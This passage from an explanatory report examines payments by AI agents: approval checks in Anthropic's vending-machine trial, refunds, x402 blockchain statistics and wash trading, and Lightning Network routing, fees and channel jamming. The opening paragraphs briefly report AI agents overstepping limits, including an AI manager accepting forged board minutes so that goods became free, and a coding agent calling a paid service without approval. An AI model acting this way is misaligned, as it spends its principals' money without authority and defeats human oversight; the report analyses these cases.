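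The person approving purchases must also be willing to refuse. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius needed human approval for purchases when it bought the PlayStation, and was only later allowed to place orders of up to $80 alone. *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025) identifies the approver as the reporter running the trial. She was there to test the agent, so the purchase is weak evidence against approval in general, but it does show that an approval step offers little protection if the approver has no interest in saving the money.

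Anthropic also tried having a second AI manage Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent after the manager arrived, but that it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. At the Journal, Claudius warned the manager that a set of board minutes looked forged, but the manager eventually accepted them and everything became free again.

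Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. *AESP* is stricter about authority and sends every approval request to the human, so a parent agent cannot approve its helper's spending. That would have prevented the fake board from winning over the AI manager, though somebody could still have tried to fool the human.

### Getting the money back

Card networks let buyers dispute a payment, and a successful dispute (a chargeback) returns their money. A stablecoin payment through x402 has no built-in equivalent. Once the blockchain has recorded the payment, the facilitator cannot reverse it, so the buyer has to persuade the seller to send the money back. If the buyer knows the seller only by a wallet address, they may not know whom to ask.

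When payments are final, honest sellers can deliver a service without worrying that the buyer will later take the money back. But an agent's errors are also harder to undo, and the effort of recovering small payments is hard to justify. An agent that bought one-cent items from 500 sellers would have to seek 500 refunds to recover $5.

Chains of agents complicate refunds further. Suppose a client's agent pays a research agent $5 by mistake, and the research agent has already paid $3 for data and $1 for computing. If it refunded the full $5, it would lose $4 unless its suppliers, who did nothing wrong, also gave refunds. Visa, which has a commercial interest in card payments, says there is no settled way to reverse such a chain of payments, and that dispute deadlines and evidence rules are designed for people buying at human speed. It is also unclear whether the user, the agent's developer,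 the platform or the merchant should be responsible for a wrong purchase.

Paying by card would not solve the whole problem, because a chargeback is easiest to justify when the seller failed to deliver or the buyer never authorized the payment. In a spending loop, the seller may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered all 288,000 times. AWS still reduced the DN42 operator's bill, but the Codex user got nothing back from OpenAI or Google.

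## What payment records show about purchases by agents

Accident reports cannot show how many agents spend money without trouble. Public blockchains should help, because anyone can look up the x402 payments on them. Most x402 activity takes place on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in October that the analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments there. But a detailed study of Base found that about 85 percent of such payments either went from a wallet to itself or stayed within a group of linked wallets.

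### What a blockchain records

Suppose an agent buys yesterday's copper price for one cent. The blockchain records the payer's wallet address, the seller's address, the amount, the time and the facilitator's address. The request and the reply travel over the ordinary web, so nobody reading the blockchain can tell what the agent asked for or whether the seller delivered it. If the agent compared ten quotes first, the nine it rejected don't appear on the blockchain either.

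Wallet addresses don't identify their owners. One firm can run 300 wallets, and another can hold a single wallet for many customers. It is also hard to tell whether an agent decided to make a purchase, because a short script that buys a copper price quote every morning leaves the same record as a language model that chose to buy it.

Even identifying x402 payments takes judgment, because the 402 reply is not recorded on the blockchain. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied payments on Base from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They counted a USDC transfer if the payer had authorized it with a signature and one of 30 known x402 facilitators had submitted it. This gave 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million. Without the facilitator requirement, the total would have been $772 million, 89 percent of it from transfers of more than $1,000.

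### Three classes of settlement

The 136.7 million payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents, which is a plausible price for a piece of data. To find out how many payments had an independent buyer and seller, Ling and colleagues traced where the payers' money came from and what the sellers did with it. They treated wallets as linked when one source had funded them and almost no other wallets, or when their addresses shared an unlikely pattern of characters. They did not link wallets through crypto exchanges, because exchanges send money to thousands of unrelated customers.

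| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of settlements | Value | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a group of linked wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 82¢ |
| Internal | Payer and seller are in the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 9¢ |
| Unattributed | The seller is outside any linked group that includes the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 63¢ |

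Three wallets made more than 90 percent of the fictitious settlements. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27.1 million times, and then all three stopped within two seconds of one another.

The largest internal group belongs to a payment service called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets identical sums of $40 or $50, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's collecting wallet. That wallet took in $415,765 and returned 98 percent of it to the funder. Because the other $6,917 left the group, the researchers classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious.

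Unattributed payments may be independent trade, or the payers and sellers may have links that the researchers missed. Only $187,861 of the $12.8 million demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name from a public catalogue, and they use this figure as the lower bound on independent trade. The upper bound is $20.3 million, the combined value of internal and unattributed payments, which blockchain data does not prove to be fictitious. Over 280 days, these bounds average $671 and about $72,000 a day.

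Ling and colleagues also examined the behavior of payers in the unattributed class. Seven people labeled a sample of payers as independent or not, and the researchers trained statistical models on those labels. The models flagged 88 percent of the 457,400 unattributed payers as resembling manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence, because real agents also pay fixed amounts at regular times, and the labelers may have found that suspicious.

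The evidence for the internal class is stronger. Three groups account for 80 percent of it, and each has evidence beyond shared funding, such as money flowing back to the funder. Even if every group without such evidence were independent, the fictitious and internal classes would together make up 72 percent of settlements instead of 85.

### Why fake trade costs so little

Wash trading is when one party controls both sides of a transaction and uses it to inflate apparent activity. On most markets the wash trader pays a fee for each fake trade, but in x402 the facilitator usually pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that network fees for all 136.7 million settlements totaled about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. A second estimate, based on fees sampled across the whole period, was $142,996, or 0.10 cents each.

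An operator with two wallets and one dollar could send a cent back and forth between them a million times. At 0.26 cents per payment, the network fees would be $2,600. If the facilitator pays those fees, the operator keeps its dollar and can advertise a million payments. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month, so making all the payments through Coinbase in one month would cost the operator $999. That would discourage an operator with little to gain, but not one that expects to earn more than $999 from looking popular.

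Operators can have a reason to inflate their payment counts. Public rankings list services by their number of completed payments, and the promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment counts as evidence of demand. Coinbase introduced its fee on January 1, 2026, and daily settlements on Base fell by about 684,000. Several of the largest groups of linked wallets also wound down that month, so the fee may not account for the whole drop.

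The records show circular payments but not the reasons for them. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions, and some of these payments may have been tests of the software.

### Listings without customers

Coinbase runs a catalogue where sellers can register so that agents can find them. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues collected its 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base. These used only 811 recipient addresses, because many listings were near-copies. Two addresses accounted for 77 percent of the listings, and together they had earned about $2,234.

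Of the 811 recipients, 624 had received at least one payment, 249 had earned at least $10, and 97 had earned at least $100. Median lifetime income among those with any income was $3.96. A seller can produce a first payment by testing its own service, so earning $10 is a better sign of customers than making a single sale.

The researchers also sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and 474 replied with a price. Some of the other hosts may work with a different kind of request, so this count probably understates the number of live services.

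The catalogue then grew quickly. By July 3, according to the tracker x402station (2026), it held 102,793 entries, with 661,060 paid calls reported for the previous 30 days, or about six per entry. Nineteen suspicious-looking entries accounted for 13 percent of those calls. The tracker has no way to link related wallets, so it would miss a scheme that spread its payments over many of them.

Easy entry was one reason to expect competition among sellers of data. The catalogue shows that listing a service is easy, but it has far fewer distinct sellers than listings, and most of those sellers have little or no record of paying customers.

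### Which payments come from agents

A payment between independent parties may still come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. Hodge's TRM Labs analysis of September 2026 tried to separate the two. It started with 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total. It then removed wallets paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half of the original value.

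Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. Under the looser test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million, under the looser test and 0.6 percent, or about $154,000, under the stricter one. Agents' monthly volume stayed at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 through 2026.

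Both tests are based on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying the same price. An agent that paid one cent every morning to look up the price of copper would fail the looser test, and a script that called several services at different prices could pass it. Hodge acknowledges that many of today's agents may serve a single purpose and pay one seller repeatedly. The range therefore depends on how agents behave as well as on how many there are.

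### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the same period can differ widely. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for one 30-day period. The protocol's website reported $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million remained after the analytics firm Artemis filtered out wash trading. Most of the gap is between the website's figure and Allium's unfiltered one.

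Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) gives Artemis's later figures. Chainalysis's report also covers several blockchains, and FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Chainalysis's combined total. OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes another count, from the crypto trading firm Keyrock.

| Count | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value | Value after screening |
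| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not stated | 176 million | $73 million | Not stated |
| Ling and colleagues | September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Artemis, in Sandmark | October 2025 to July 2026 | Several, including Base, Polygon and Solana | 215.6 million | $96.2 million | $59.8 million |
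| TRM Labs, in Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | To September 2026 | Base, Solana and others | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | Not stated |

The difference between Artemis's and TRM Labs' totals comes mostly from Polygon. Artemis recorded $12 million in payments there in June 2026 and $29 million in July, after none from March to May. Without those payments, its total would be about $55 million, close to TRM Labs' $52.7 million. TRM Labs' total also covers Polygon, but it is slightly lower than what Ling and colleagues had already found on Base and Solana by June. TRM Labs must therefore have left out nearly all of the Polygon payments, perhaps because its list of facilitators was different.

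The Polygon surge may not represent many new customers. Sandmark notes that Polygon carried between 224,000 and 248,000 payments almost every day in July, a steady volume that looks more like one large automated workflow than thousands of separate buyers. Polygon was also running a $1 million program that refunded network fees to facilitators. However, Artemis flagged only about 2 percent of all July payments as artificial.

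Artemis seems to agree with Ling and colleagues about the most obvious fakes. Artemis rejected 71 million payments, about 41 million of them on Solana, which leaves 30 million on all other blockchains. Ling and colleagues classed 29 million payments on Base alone as fictitious. But Artemis accepted 125.6 million payments on Base as real, while Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million that left a linked group. Artemis's total of real payments therefore probably includes most of the internal settlements.

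Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, examined one case that Artemis's filter had passed. In the second half of January 2026, 30 new wallets made 92 percent of 2.1 million payments on Polygon. Nearly all of the 2.1 million were for one cent and went to the same address, and the 30 wallets all sharply reduced their payments on February 1. Four Pillars could not tell whether the wallets belonged to agents collecting data or to someone inflating the numbers. Artemis does not publish its full method, because operators could use it to avoid detection, so outsiders can't check the filter's criteria.

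Chainalysis seems to count more narrowly. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted 138.5 million transactions on Base through September. That is barely above Ling and colleagues' total for June, although Artemis found 11.1 million genuine payments on Base in July alone.

The main counts also leave out some busy networks. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reported a month of x402 activity in October. The value may be tiny. An earlier report, *x402 Protocol Fuels 1.4M AI Agent Transactions on Ripple XRPL* (Francis, 2026), put merchants' total receipts at 4,463 XRP, the network's own token, or about 0.003 XRP per transaction.

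Database labels can hide these problems. Dune, which supplies blockchain data to analysts, identifies x402 payments by their facilitator and labels them, with high confidence, as commerce between businesses. An analyst who relies on that label alone could count a wallet's payments to itself as trade.

### Real purchases that the counts misjudge or miss

Payments between wallets that one company funds can reflect real sales. Suppose a company has 300 customers, gives each customer's agent a wallet, and bills the customers by card. Each time an agent uses the service, its wallet pays one cent to the company's collecting wallet, and the company uses those cents to refill the agents' wallets. The same money keeps circulating, but every payment matches something a customer bought.

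The lnpay group may work this way. Ling and colleagues cite its product page as an example of a provider that holds wallets for its users' agents and funds them from one treasury. The service is called the AIsa Payment Gateway on that page, and the January payments on Polygon also went to AIsa, which charges agents for data from sites such as X. If these payments were for customers, the counts would measure real use, but they would show one company's traffic rather than adoption by many independent firms.

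Private billing doesn't appear on a blockchain. The coding agent that called OpenAI's paid service without approval used an ordinary account key, so its requests are missing from every total in the table. Card purchases through MPP are missing too. The blockchain part of MPP settled only about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions during its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

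Payment counts can be too high because they include payments a wallet makes to itself, but they can also be too low. In one form of MPP, a buyer locks up money on the blockchain, uses a service many times, and settles later. Dune's data include the settlement but not each use, so a thousand purchases might appear as one payment.

### A few large operators and a small base of customers

The cumulative count is a poor measure of current demand because 107 million of Ling and colleagues' 136.7 million settlements date from November and December 2025. Meanwhile, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December and 14,581 in January. The average wallet made 23 payments in October and 920 in December. A service attracting new customers would normally have more payers and a steadier number of payments from each.

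Later months show better signs of real use. Artemis's adjusted value for Base has stayed between $1.4 million and $2.2 million a month since March, and Artemis puts the average payment there in July at about 20 cents. Levine describes customers with ordinary reasons to buy, such as sales teams whose agents look up contact details for a few cents, and bought the data for the article through x402 for a total of 47 cents. Levine is an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto and so has an interest in the sector's growth, but these examples do not depend on the disputed totals.

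Ling and colleagues measured how much each frequent payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for customers of catalogue services outside any linked group, 0.12 for internal payers and 0.08 for fictitious ones. The catalogue customers' payments probably follow somebody's working day, which fits agents doing jobs for office staff but also fits people running scripts by hand.

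Chainalysis interprets its own data more optimistically. In late 2025, the median wallet waited 73 days after receiving money before it paid for anything, Grigera Naón reported, but by the third quarter of 2026 the wait was only 18 minutes. About 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. These changes suggest that developers now fund agents for continuing work. However, linked wallets run by one operator would also spend quickly and receive regular refills. In one of Ling and colleagues' internal groups, the money returned to the operator 16 seconds after the operator had funded a paying wallet.

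Counting buyers instead of payments makes the market look healthier but much smaller. x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026) found 2,476 active buyers in the 30 days to May 2 and classed 1,678 of them as ordinary users, but it judged only 49 percent of the volume to be real. In the fall, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live tracker, attributed 87 percent of the agent payments it tracks to 446 addresses. Of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid, about half did so only once, and the tracker could match only 584 to a named agent.

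Other parts of the system are just as concentrated. Coinbase submitted 64 percent of the settlements Ling and colleagues studied, and one recipient received 23 percent of them. The 112 busiest paying wallets accounted for half of all settlements, but when the researchers grouped linked wallets, they found that just three operators accounted for half.

This concentration makes it hard to look for collusion in these records. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common. To tell whether sellers were competing, an investigator would need to see buyers switch between them after a price change, and the largest flows on Base contain almost no such buyers.

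## Payment channel networks: routing, liquidity and fees

A payment channel lets a buyer and seller pay each other without recording each payment on a blockchain. They lock up money once, keep a running account between themselves, and record only the channel's opening and closing. The best-studied network of such channels is Bitcoin's Lightning Network, which launched in 2018. People, shops and exchanges have used it for years, so it offers evidence on problems that agents would face if they paid this way.

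### One channel, from opening to closing

Suppose an agent often buys figures from one data seller at 10 satoshis each. (A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin.) The agent's software locks 10,000 satoshis on the blockchain so that spending them requires both parties' signatures. The agent's balance starts at 10,000 and the seller's at zero. After the first purchase both sign a new split, 9,990 to 10, and after the second, 9,980 to 20. The total, called the channel's capacity, never changes. If they close the channel after 600 purchases, the blockchain pays 4,000 to the agent and 6,000 to the seller, and the 600 purchases have needed only two blockchain transactions.

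The agent could try to cheat by closing the channel with an old split that gave it more. To deter this, Lightning makes a party that closes without the other's cooperation wait for its money. If the other party proves during the wait that the split was out of date, that party can take the whole balance as a penalty. In *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, Kumar (2026) traced 973,581 closings between January 2018 and October 2026 and found only 950 penalties. About a third came from one week in autumn 2026 and matched a software bug that published old splits. Cheating that nobody punished would look like an ordinary closing, so the true number of attempts may be higher.

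The median public channel that closed in 2026 incurred 785 satoshis in blockchain fees over its lifetime. That is less than one satoshi per payment over 1,000 payments, but nearly 79 per payment over ten. A channel therefore suits an agent that pays the same seller many times.

The option to force a payment channel closed offers little legal-style protection for any single small purchase, because nobody would use it over a disputed 10 satoshis. In 2026, a forced closing typically cost 925 satoshis in fees, compared with 197 for a cooperative one, and the party that forced it waited a median of 2.5 days for its own balance.

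### Paying a stranger through intermediaries

An agent with fifty suppliers would need fifty channels, each with money locked in it. Lightning avoids this by passing payments through intermediaries, or routers, that already have channels with both sides. With one router, a 100-satoshi payment works like this:

1. The seller's software picks a secret number and sends the agent its hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the number.
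2. The agent offers the router 101 satoshis from their shared channel if the router produces the secret before a deadline.
3. The router offers the seller 100 satoshis on the same condition, with an earlier deadline.
4. The seller reveals the secret and collects 100 satoshis. The router now knows the secret too and uses it to collect 101 from the agent.

If the seller never reveals the secret, both offers expire and everyone keeps their money. The gap between the deadlines gives the router time to collect after it has paid. Kumar found that half of public channels set this gap at 80 blocks (about 13 hours at Bitcoin's usual pace) or more. Among payments that ended up on the blockchain since 2021, Kumar found only 38 in which a router paid out and failed to collect.

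The router pays the seller from its own coins. It gains 101 satoshis in one channel and gives up 100 in its channel with the seller, so it needs at least 100 on its own side of that second channel. If the second channel holds 10,000 satoshis but 9,960 of them already belong to the seller, the payment fails because the router has only 40 to send and the seller's share can only move toward the router.

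### Small payments cost too much and large ones get stuck

Each router sets its own fee, a base fee plus a proportion of the amount. Béres, Seres and Benczúr (2019), in *A Cryptoeconomic Traffic Analysis of Bitcoin's Lightning Network*, found that most channels in early 2019 used the standard software's default settings, a base fee of 1 satoshi plus one millionth of the amount. Three routers on those settings charge a total of about 3 satoshis to forward a small payment, which is 3 percent of a 100-satoshi payment and 300 percent of a 1-satoshi payment.

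The sender also has to guess which routes will work, because Lightning publishes each channel's capacity but keeps the balances private. Pickhardt and Richter (2021), in *Optimally Reliable & Cheap Payment Flows on the Lightning Network*, start from the assumption that every possible split is equally likely. The chance that a channel of capacity *u* can forward an amount *x* is then

(*u* + 1 − *x*) / (*u* + 1),

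and the chances for successive channels multiply. The table applies both formulas to a route with three routers. The sender knows its own balance, which leaves three uncertain channels, each with a capacity of 100,000 satoshis.

| Payment (satoshis) | Total fee (satoshis) | Fee as share of payment | Chance that the first attempt succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 300% | 99.997% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3% | 99.7% |
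| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.03% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 3.15 | 0.006% | 12.5% |

Micropayments are the most likely to get through, but the fee is also hardest to justify for them. The estimated chances of success are also too optimistic for many real channels, because most of a channel's money tends to end up on one side, according to *A Mathematical Theory of Payment Channel Networks* (Pickhardt, 2026). If all three channels were completely one-sided, and each was equally likely to lean either way, even a 1-satoshi payment would get through on only one attempt in eight.

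Senders' software deals with this by trial and error. In 2021 most of it tried the cheapest routes first, which Pickhardt and Richter considered a mistake. A search for the lowest fee tends to fill cheap channels to capacity, and that works only if the entire balance happens to be on the right side. A search for reliability alone would let routers charge whatever they liked. Their method splits a payment across several routes and minimizes, over all channels,

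−log(chance of success) + *μ* × fee,

where a larger *μ* makes the sender accept more risk to save money. In their experiments, fewer than ten rounds of attempts were enough to deliver payments close to the sender's entire balance.

They also proposed abolishing the base fee, because the fee makes the cheapest way to split a payment very hard to compute. This would help anyone sending tiny amounts. At a rate of one millionth, three routers would together charge three millionths of a satoshi to forward one satoshi. But a router would then have almost no reason to forward such payments.

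A better route search cannot help a payment that no combination of channels can carry. Pickhardt calls such payments infeasible and points out that each needs at least one blockchain transaction to go through. If a blockchain handles *ζ* transactions a second and a share *ρ* of payments is infeasible, the network can sustain at most *ζ*/*ρ* payments a second. Bitcoin handles about seven transactions a second, so if 1 percent of payments are infeasible, Lightning can sustain at most about 700 payments a second. To match the card network Visa's reported peak of 47,000 a second, no more than 0.015 percent of payments could be infeasible.

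The best-known measurements of how often payments succeed are old. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which more than 80 percent of $10 payments failed even after up to 25 retries. Routing software has changed since, so that figure is a poor guide to 2026. *Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?* (Kumar, 2026) examined the 4,435 public nodes (the computers that hold channels) that could route payments in August. For 79.8 percent of pairs, some path had enough capacity for 100,000 satoshis. That figure is only an upper limit on success, because some of those paths would still have failed when the money was on the wrong side of a channel.

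### What routers earn

Routers must lock up money to forward payments, and in 2019 they earned very little on it. Béres and colleagues simulated 5,000 payments a day of 60,000 satoshis each (about $5 at the time) on 40 daily snapshots of the network, with senders always choosing the cheapest route. They picked these settings because they reproduced the traffic and income that one large operator, LNBIG, had reported for itself.

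LNBIG provided about half of the network's capacity and earned roughly 0.004 percent a year on it. Only one of the 25 operators came close to a 5 percent return. It earned 3.5 percent and charged more than 4,000 satoshis per payment. Several others would also have needed to charge a few thousand satoshis, about as much as a blockchain transaction then cost. LNBIG could have raised its return about fifteenfold by keeping only 1 percent of its capacity, which suggests that it had locked up far more than its traffic required.

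These returns may well have improved. *Rational Economic Behaviours in the Bitcoin Lightning Network* (Carotti, Sguanci and Sidiropoulos, 2023) still took it as established that most large routers lost out by participating. But Bitfinex's *How Institutions and Businesses are Using Lightning* cites an estimate by the financial company River that Lightning carried $1.17 billion in November 2025, about 1,500 times the monthly traffic in the 2019 simulation. Part of that increase reflects bitcoin's higher price. River's estimate draws on data from operators with more than half of the network's capacity, and it covers payment volume, not the fees routers earned.

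The routers had market power even though their fees were low. When Béres and colleagues removed one of the 50 highest-earning routers, on average at least 30 percent of the payments it had carried had no other route. They calculated that high-earning routers could have earned more by raising their base fees by a few hundred satoshis. The gains could have been far larger if routers had raised fees one after another.

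Lightning routers publish their fees, and visible prices make tacit collusion easier to sustain, as in the pricing experiments. In the 2019 data, however, routers charged too little, and most never changed the default fees. That could change if operators let profit-seeking software set their fees.

Fees could hurt agents making micropayments even without collusion. A base fee of 300 satoshis adds 0.5 percent to a 60,000-satoshi payment but is thirty times the size of a 10-satoshi payment. Software that sets fees to maximize revenue from ordinary customers could price the smallest payments out of the network.

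### Dependence on a few hubs

Lin, Primicerio and colleagues (2020), in *Lightning Network*, found that 10 percent of nodes held 80 percent of the bitcoins in Lightning's first 18 months. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything, averaged 0.88. They also found that removing the best-connected nodes broke the network into many pieces.

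Later work confirms both findings. *A Centrality Analysis of the Lightning Network* (2022) found that the top 10 percent of nodes lay on the vast majority of payment routes, and that their share was growing. *Topological and Temporal Stability Analysis of the Lightning Network* (2025) found that the Gini coefficient for how often each node lies on the shortest routes stayed above 0.95, although real payments do not always take the shortest route.

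Kumar then tested how losing particular nodes would affect the network of August 2026. Removing 136 nodes at random barely affected the rest, and 78.2 percent of the surviving pairs could still exchange a payment of 100,000 satoshis. Removing the 136 nodes with the most channels reduced that share to 27.6 percent. Losing a single node run by the company ACINQ lowered it by 15.9 percentage points, more than four times the effect of losing all 619 nodes that ran Core Lightning, one of the network's four main programs. ACINQ held only 4.9 percent of capacity, but its node mattered because many small nodes had no other adequate link. The two largest nodes by capacity, both exchanges, were not among the six most critical.

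Large operators also determine how much money the network holds. Public capacity reached a record 5,637 bitcoins in December 2025, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin’s Lightning Network Capacity Hits New-All Time High*, which credited institutions for the rise. Spark's *State of the Lightning Network in 2026* reported about 4,898 bitcoins by May 2026. Kumar's data showed about 3,700 in early October, roughly a third below the record, although the three counts come from different observers. By October 4, 38 percent of the channels open on August 1 had closed. Ten operators took part in 31 percent of the closings, led by the exchange Kraken, which was moving to a new node.

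An agent could likewise lose its routes because of a business decision by a company it has never dealt with. A hub may also learn a great deal about the agents that depend on it. A router normally sees only the node before it and the node after it, but when it is the only router on a route, these are the buyer and the seller. In the 2019 simulation, an average of 16 percent of payments passed through only one router. The share rose to 34 percent when every recipient was a merchant, which is closer to how a purchasing agent would use the network.

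### Payments that never finish

A router collects its fee only if the secret comes back. While it waits, it can't use the money it has promised for other payments. The pending payment also takes up one of at most 483 slots in each direction of a channel.

In channel jamming, an attacker sends payments to itself through other people's channels and withholds the secret needed to complete them. It cancels the payments just before the deadline, gets all its money back and owes no fee. With 483 payments of one satoshi each, the attacker can block a channel that holds millions of satoshis, possibly for days.

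A slow seller could do much the same by accident if its software accepts a conditional payment, works on the job for an hour and only then reveals the secret. Each sale would occupy a slot in every channel along the route for that hour. If all traffic were like this, a channel could carry only one payment every seven or eight seconds in each direction.

Stuck payments can also force channels to close. Kumar identified 6,951 payments that were each pending in at least two channels when those channels closed by force. One payment was involved in 18 such closings. Of the 6,951 payments, 96 percent had expired in every channel. Faulty software and deliberate jamming would both leave this pattern. An attacker who cancels the payments in time leaves no trace on the blockchain, so these records cannot show how common jamming is.

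One proposed defense is a small upfront fee that routers keep even when a payment fails. Suppose each of three routers charges a tenth of a satoshi per attempt. An attacker that keeps 483 slots full all day with payments that fail after ten seconds would pay about 1.25 million satoshis, but only about 290 if it held each payment for 12 hours. An honest agent whose 10-satoshi purchase succeeded on the third attempt would owe 0.9 satoshis in upfront fees, or 9 percent of the price, plus the ordinary routing fee.

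Reputation rules are better suited to payments that stay pending for a long time. A router could reserve some of its slots and money for neighbors whose past payments completed promptly. *Unjamming Lightning* (Shikhelman and Tikhomirov, 2022) recommended combining fees against rapid failures with reputation against long delays. *Flood & Loot* (2020), which describes an attack that steals pending payments, had already suggested limiting a neighbor's pending payments according to its reputation. An attacker would then have to behave well for a long time before attacking, which makes the attack more expensive. The drawback is that, during an attack, an agent with no history would have to compete with the attacker for the unreserved slots.

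### Constant buying drains a channel

Most purchasing agents only send money, and most of the services they buy from only receive it, which drains the sender's side of a channel. If a channel starts with 50 satoshis on each side and every payment is one satoshi in the same direction, the 51st payment fails. If each payment is equally likely to go either way, the first failure comes after about 2,600 payments on average, because most payments cancel each other out.

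The time until the first payment fails in a network also depends on the network's layout. In *Payment-failure times for random Lightning paths*, Abedesselam, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) derived limits on this time from each channel's capacity and the number of shortest routes that cross it. One-way spending may already have had a small effect by 2019, when merchants' channels lasted about 5 percent less time than average. Béres and colleagues suspected that customers' payments were using them up.

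Routers can charge more in the direction that is running out of funds, but Pickhardt argues that fees cannot change who wants to pay whom. The usual fee formula may even worsen depletion, because senders looking for the lowest fee keep using the cheap channels until they are empty. In a simulation by Béres and colleagues, most of the leading routers earned more once cheaper channels had run out. Pickhardt suggests charging the same fee in both directions, raising fees as a channel empties, or having routers coordinate to refill channels. Coordinated refilling would require competitors to cooperate regularly, and it would be important that they not coordinate prices as well.

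For an agent with one regular supplier, a direct channel avoids the routers altogether. Suppose it spends *s* satoshis a day, a channel costs *c* to open and close, and locking up one satoshi costs *r* a day in lost interest. A deposit of *D* lasts *D*/*s* days and stays locked until the channel closes, so the daily cost is

*cs*/*D* + *rD*.

The cost is lowest when *D* = √(*cs*/*r*), where it equals 2√(*csr*), so spending four times as much only doubles the cost. Guasoni, Huberman and Shikhelman (2021) found the same square-root rule for one-way channels in *Lightning Network Economics*. For balanced two-way channels, the cost grows only with the cube root of the payment rate.

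At 2026 fees, a direct channel costs an agent much less than sending many tiny payments through routers. The median channel that closed cooperatively that year had cost 626 satoshis over its life. At 5 percent annual interest, an agent spending 10,000 satoshis a day should deposit about 214,000, which lasts three weeks. Its overhead is then 59 satoshis a day. If it spent the same amount in one-satoshi purchases through three routers charging default fees, it would pay them 30,000 satoshis a day. The saving shrinks when many users compete for space on the blockchain. Channels that closed in 2023 and 2024 had typically cost several times as much as those that closed in 2026.

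### L402 and batched x402

Agents can already pay through Lightning with L402, a protocol that Lightning Labs introduced in 2020. A purchase starts as in x402, but the agent then pays a Lightning invoice and receives the seller's secret, which serves as its receipt. According to Lightning Labs' *The Future Is Now* (2026), the secret works together with an access token that the server issued. The holder can narrow the token, for example to read-only access, and then, according to Lightning Labs' documentation, pass it to another agent. The receipt proves payment but, like an x402 settlement, does not show that the data were any good.

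Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) announced tools that let agents run Lightning nodes, with the signing keys on a separate machine and credentials that permit only payments. Evidence that agents use them is thin. Lightning Labs and The Defiant's *Lightning Labs Launches Site for L402 Bitcoin Agent Payments* both name the same live user, Loop, a service for moving bitcoin in and out of Lightning. Alby, which sells Lightning wallets, reports in *402 charted tracking the rise of l402 x402 and mpp* that a catalogue of paid services using L402, x402 and MPP grew about sevenfold between February and June 2026. That figure counts services for sale, and Coinbase's catalogue has already shown that listings can far exceed demand. Lightning payments are private, so outsiders cannot check how many of these services anyone pays for.

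The batched vouchers that x402 offers for very cheap requests are a simpler kind of channel. According to x402's *Batch Settlement*, money moves only one way, and each voucher states the total owed so far. After 300 one-cent requests, the agent has signed a voucher for $3.00, and the seller needs to keep only that one. Lightning's penalty is unnecessary because the seller would only lose money by submitting an older voucher. Payments don't pass through routers, so there are no routing fees and no intermediate channels that could be drained or that an attacker could jam. The deposit also caps runaway spending, as long as it isn't refilled automatically.

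Direct channels require a separate deposit for every seller. An agent that keeps $5 with each of fifty suppliers has $250 locked up, even if it spends only $10 a week. *Batched settlement*, from USDC issuer Circle, describes a way to avoid this. The buyer deposits money once with Circle and pays different sellers from that balance, and Circle settles the net amounts in batches. Circle puts the network cost at $0.000001 per payment, compared with the $0.001 Coinbase charges to submit one x402 payment. *A402* (2026) proposes a similar pool that would combine many channels' settlements and tie each payment to the completion of the service. Pools reduce the money an agent has to lock up, but every purchase then depends on one operator, and an outage there could stop the agent from paying any of its suppliers.

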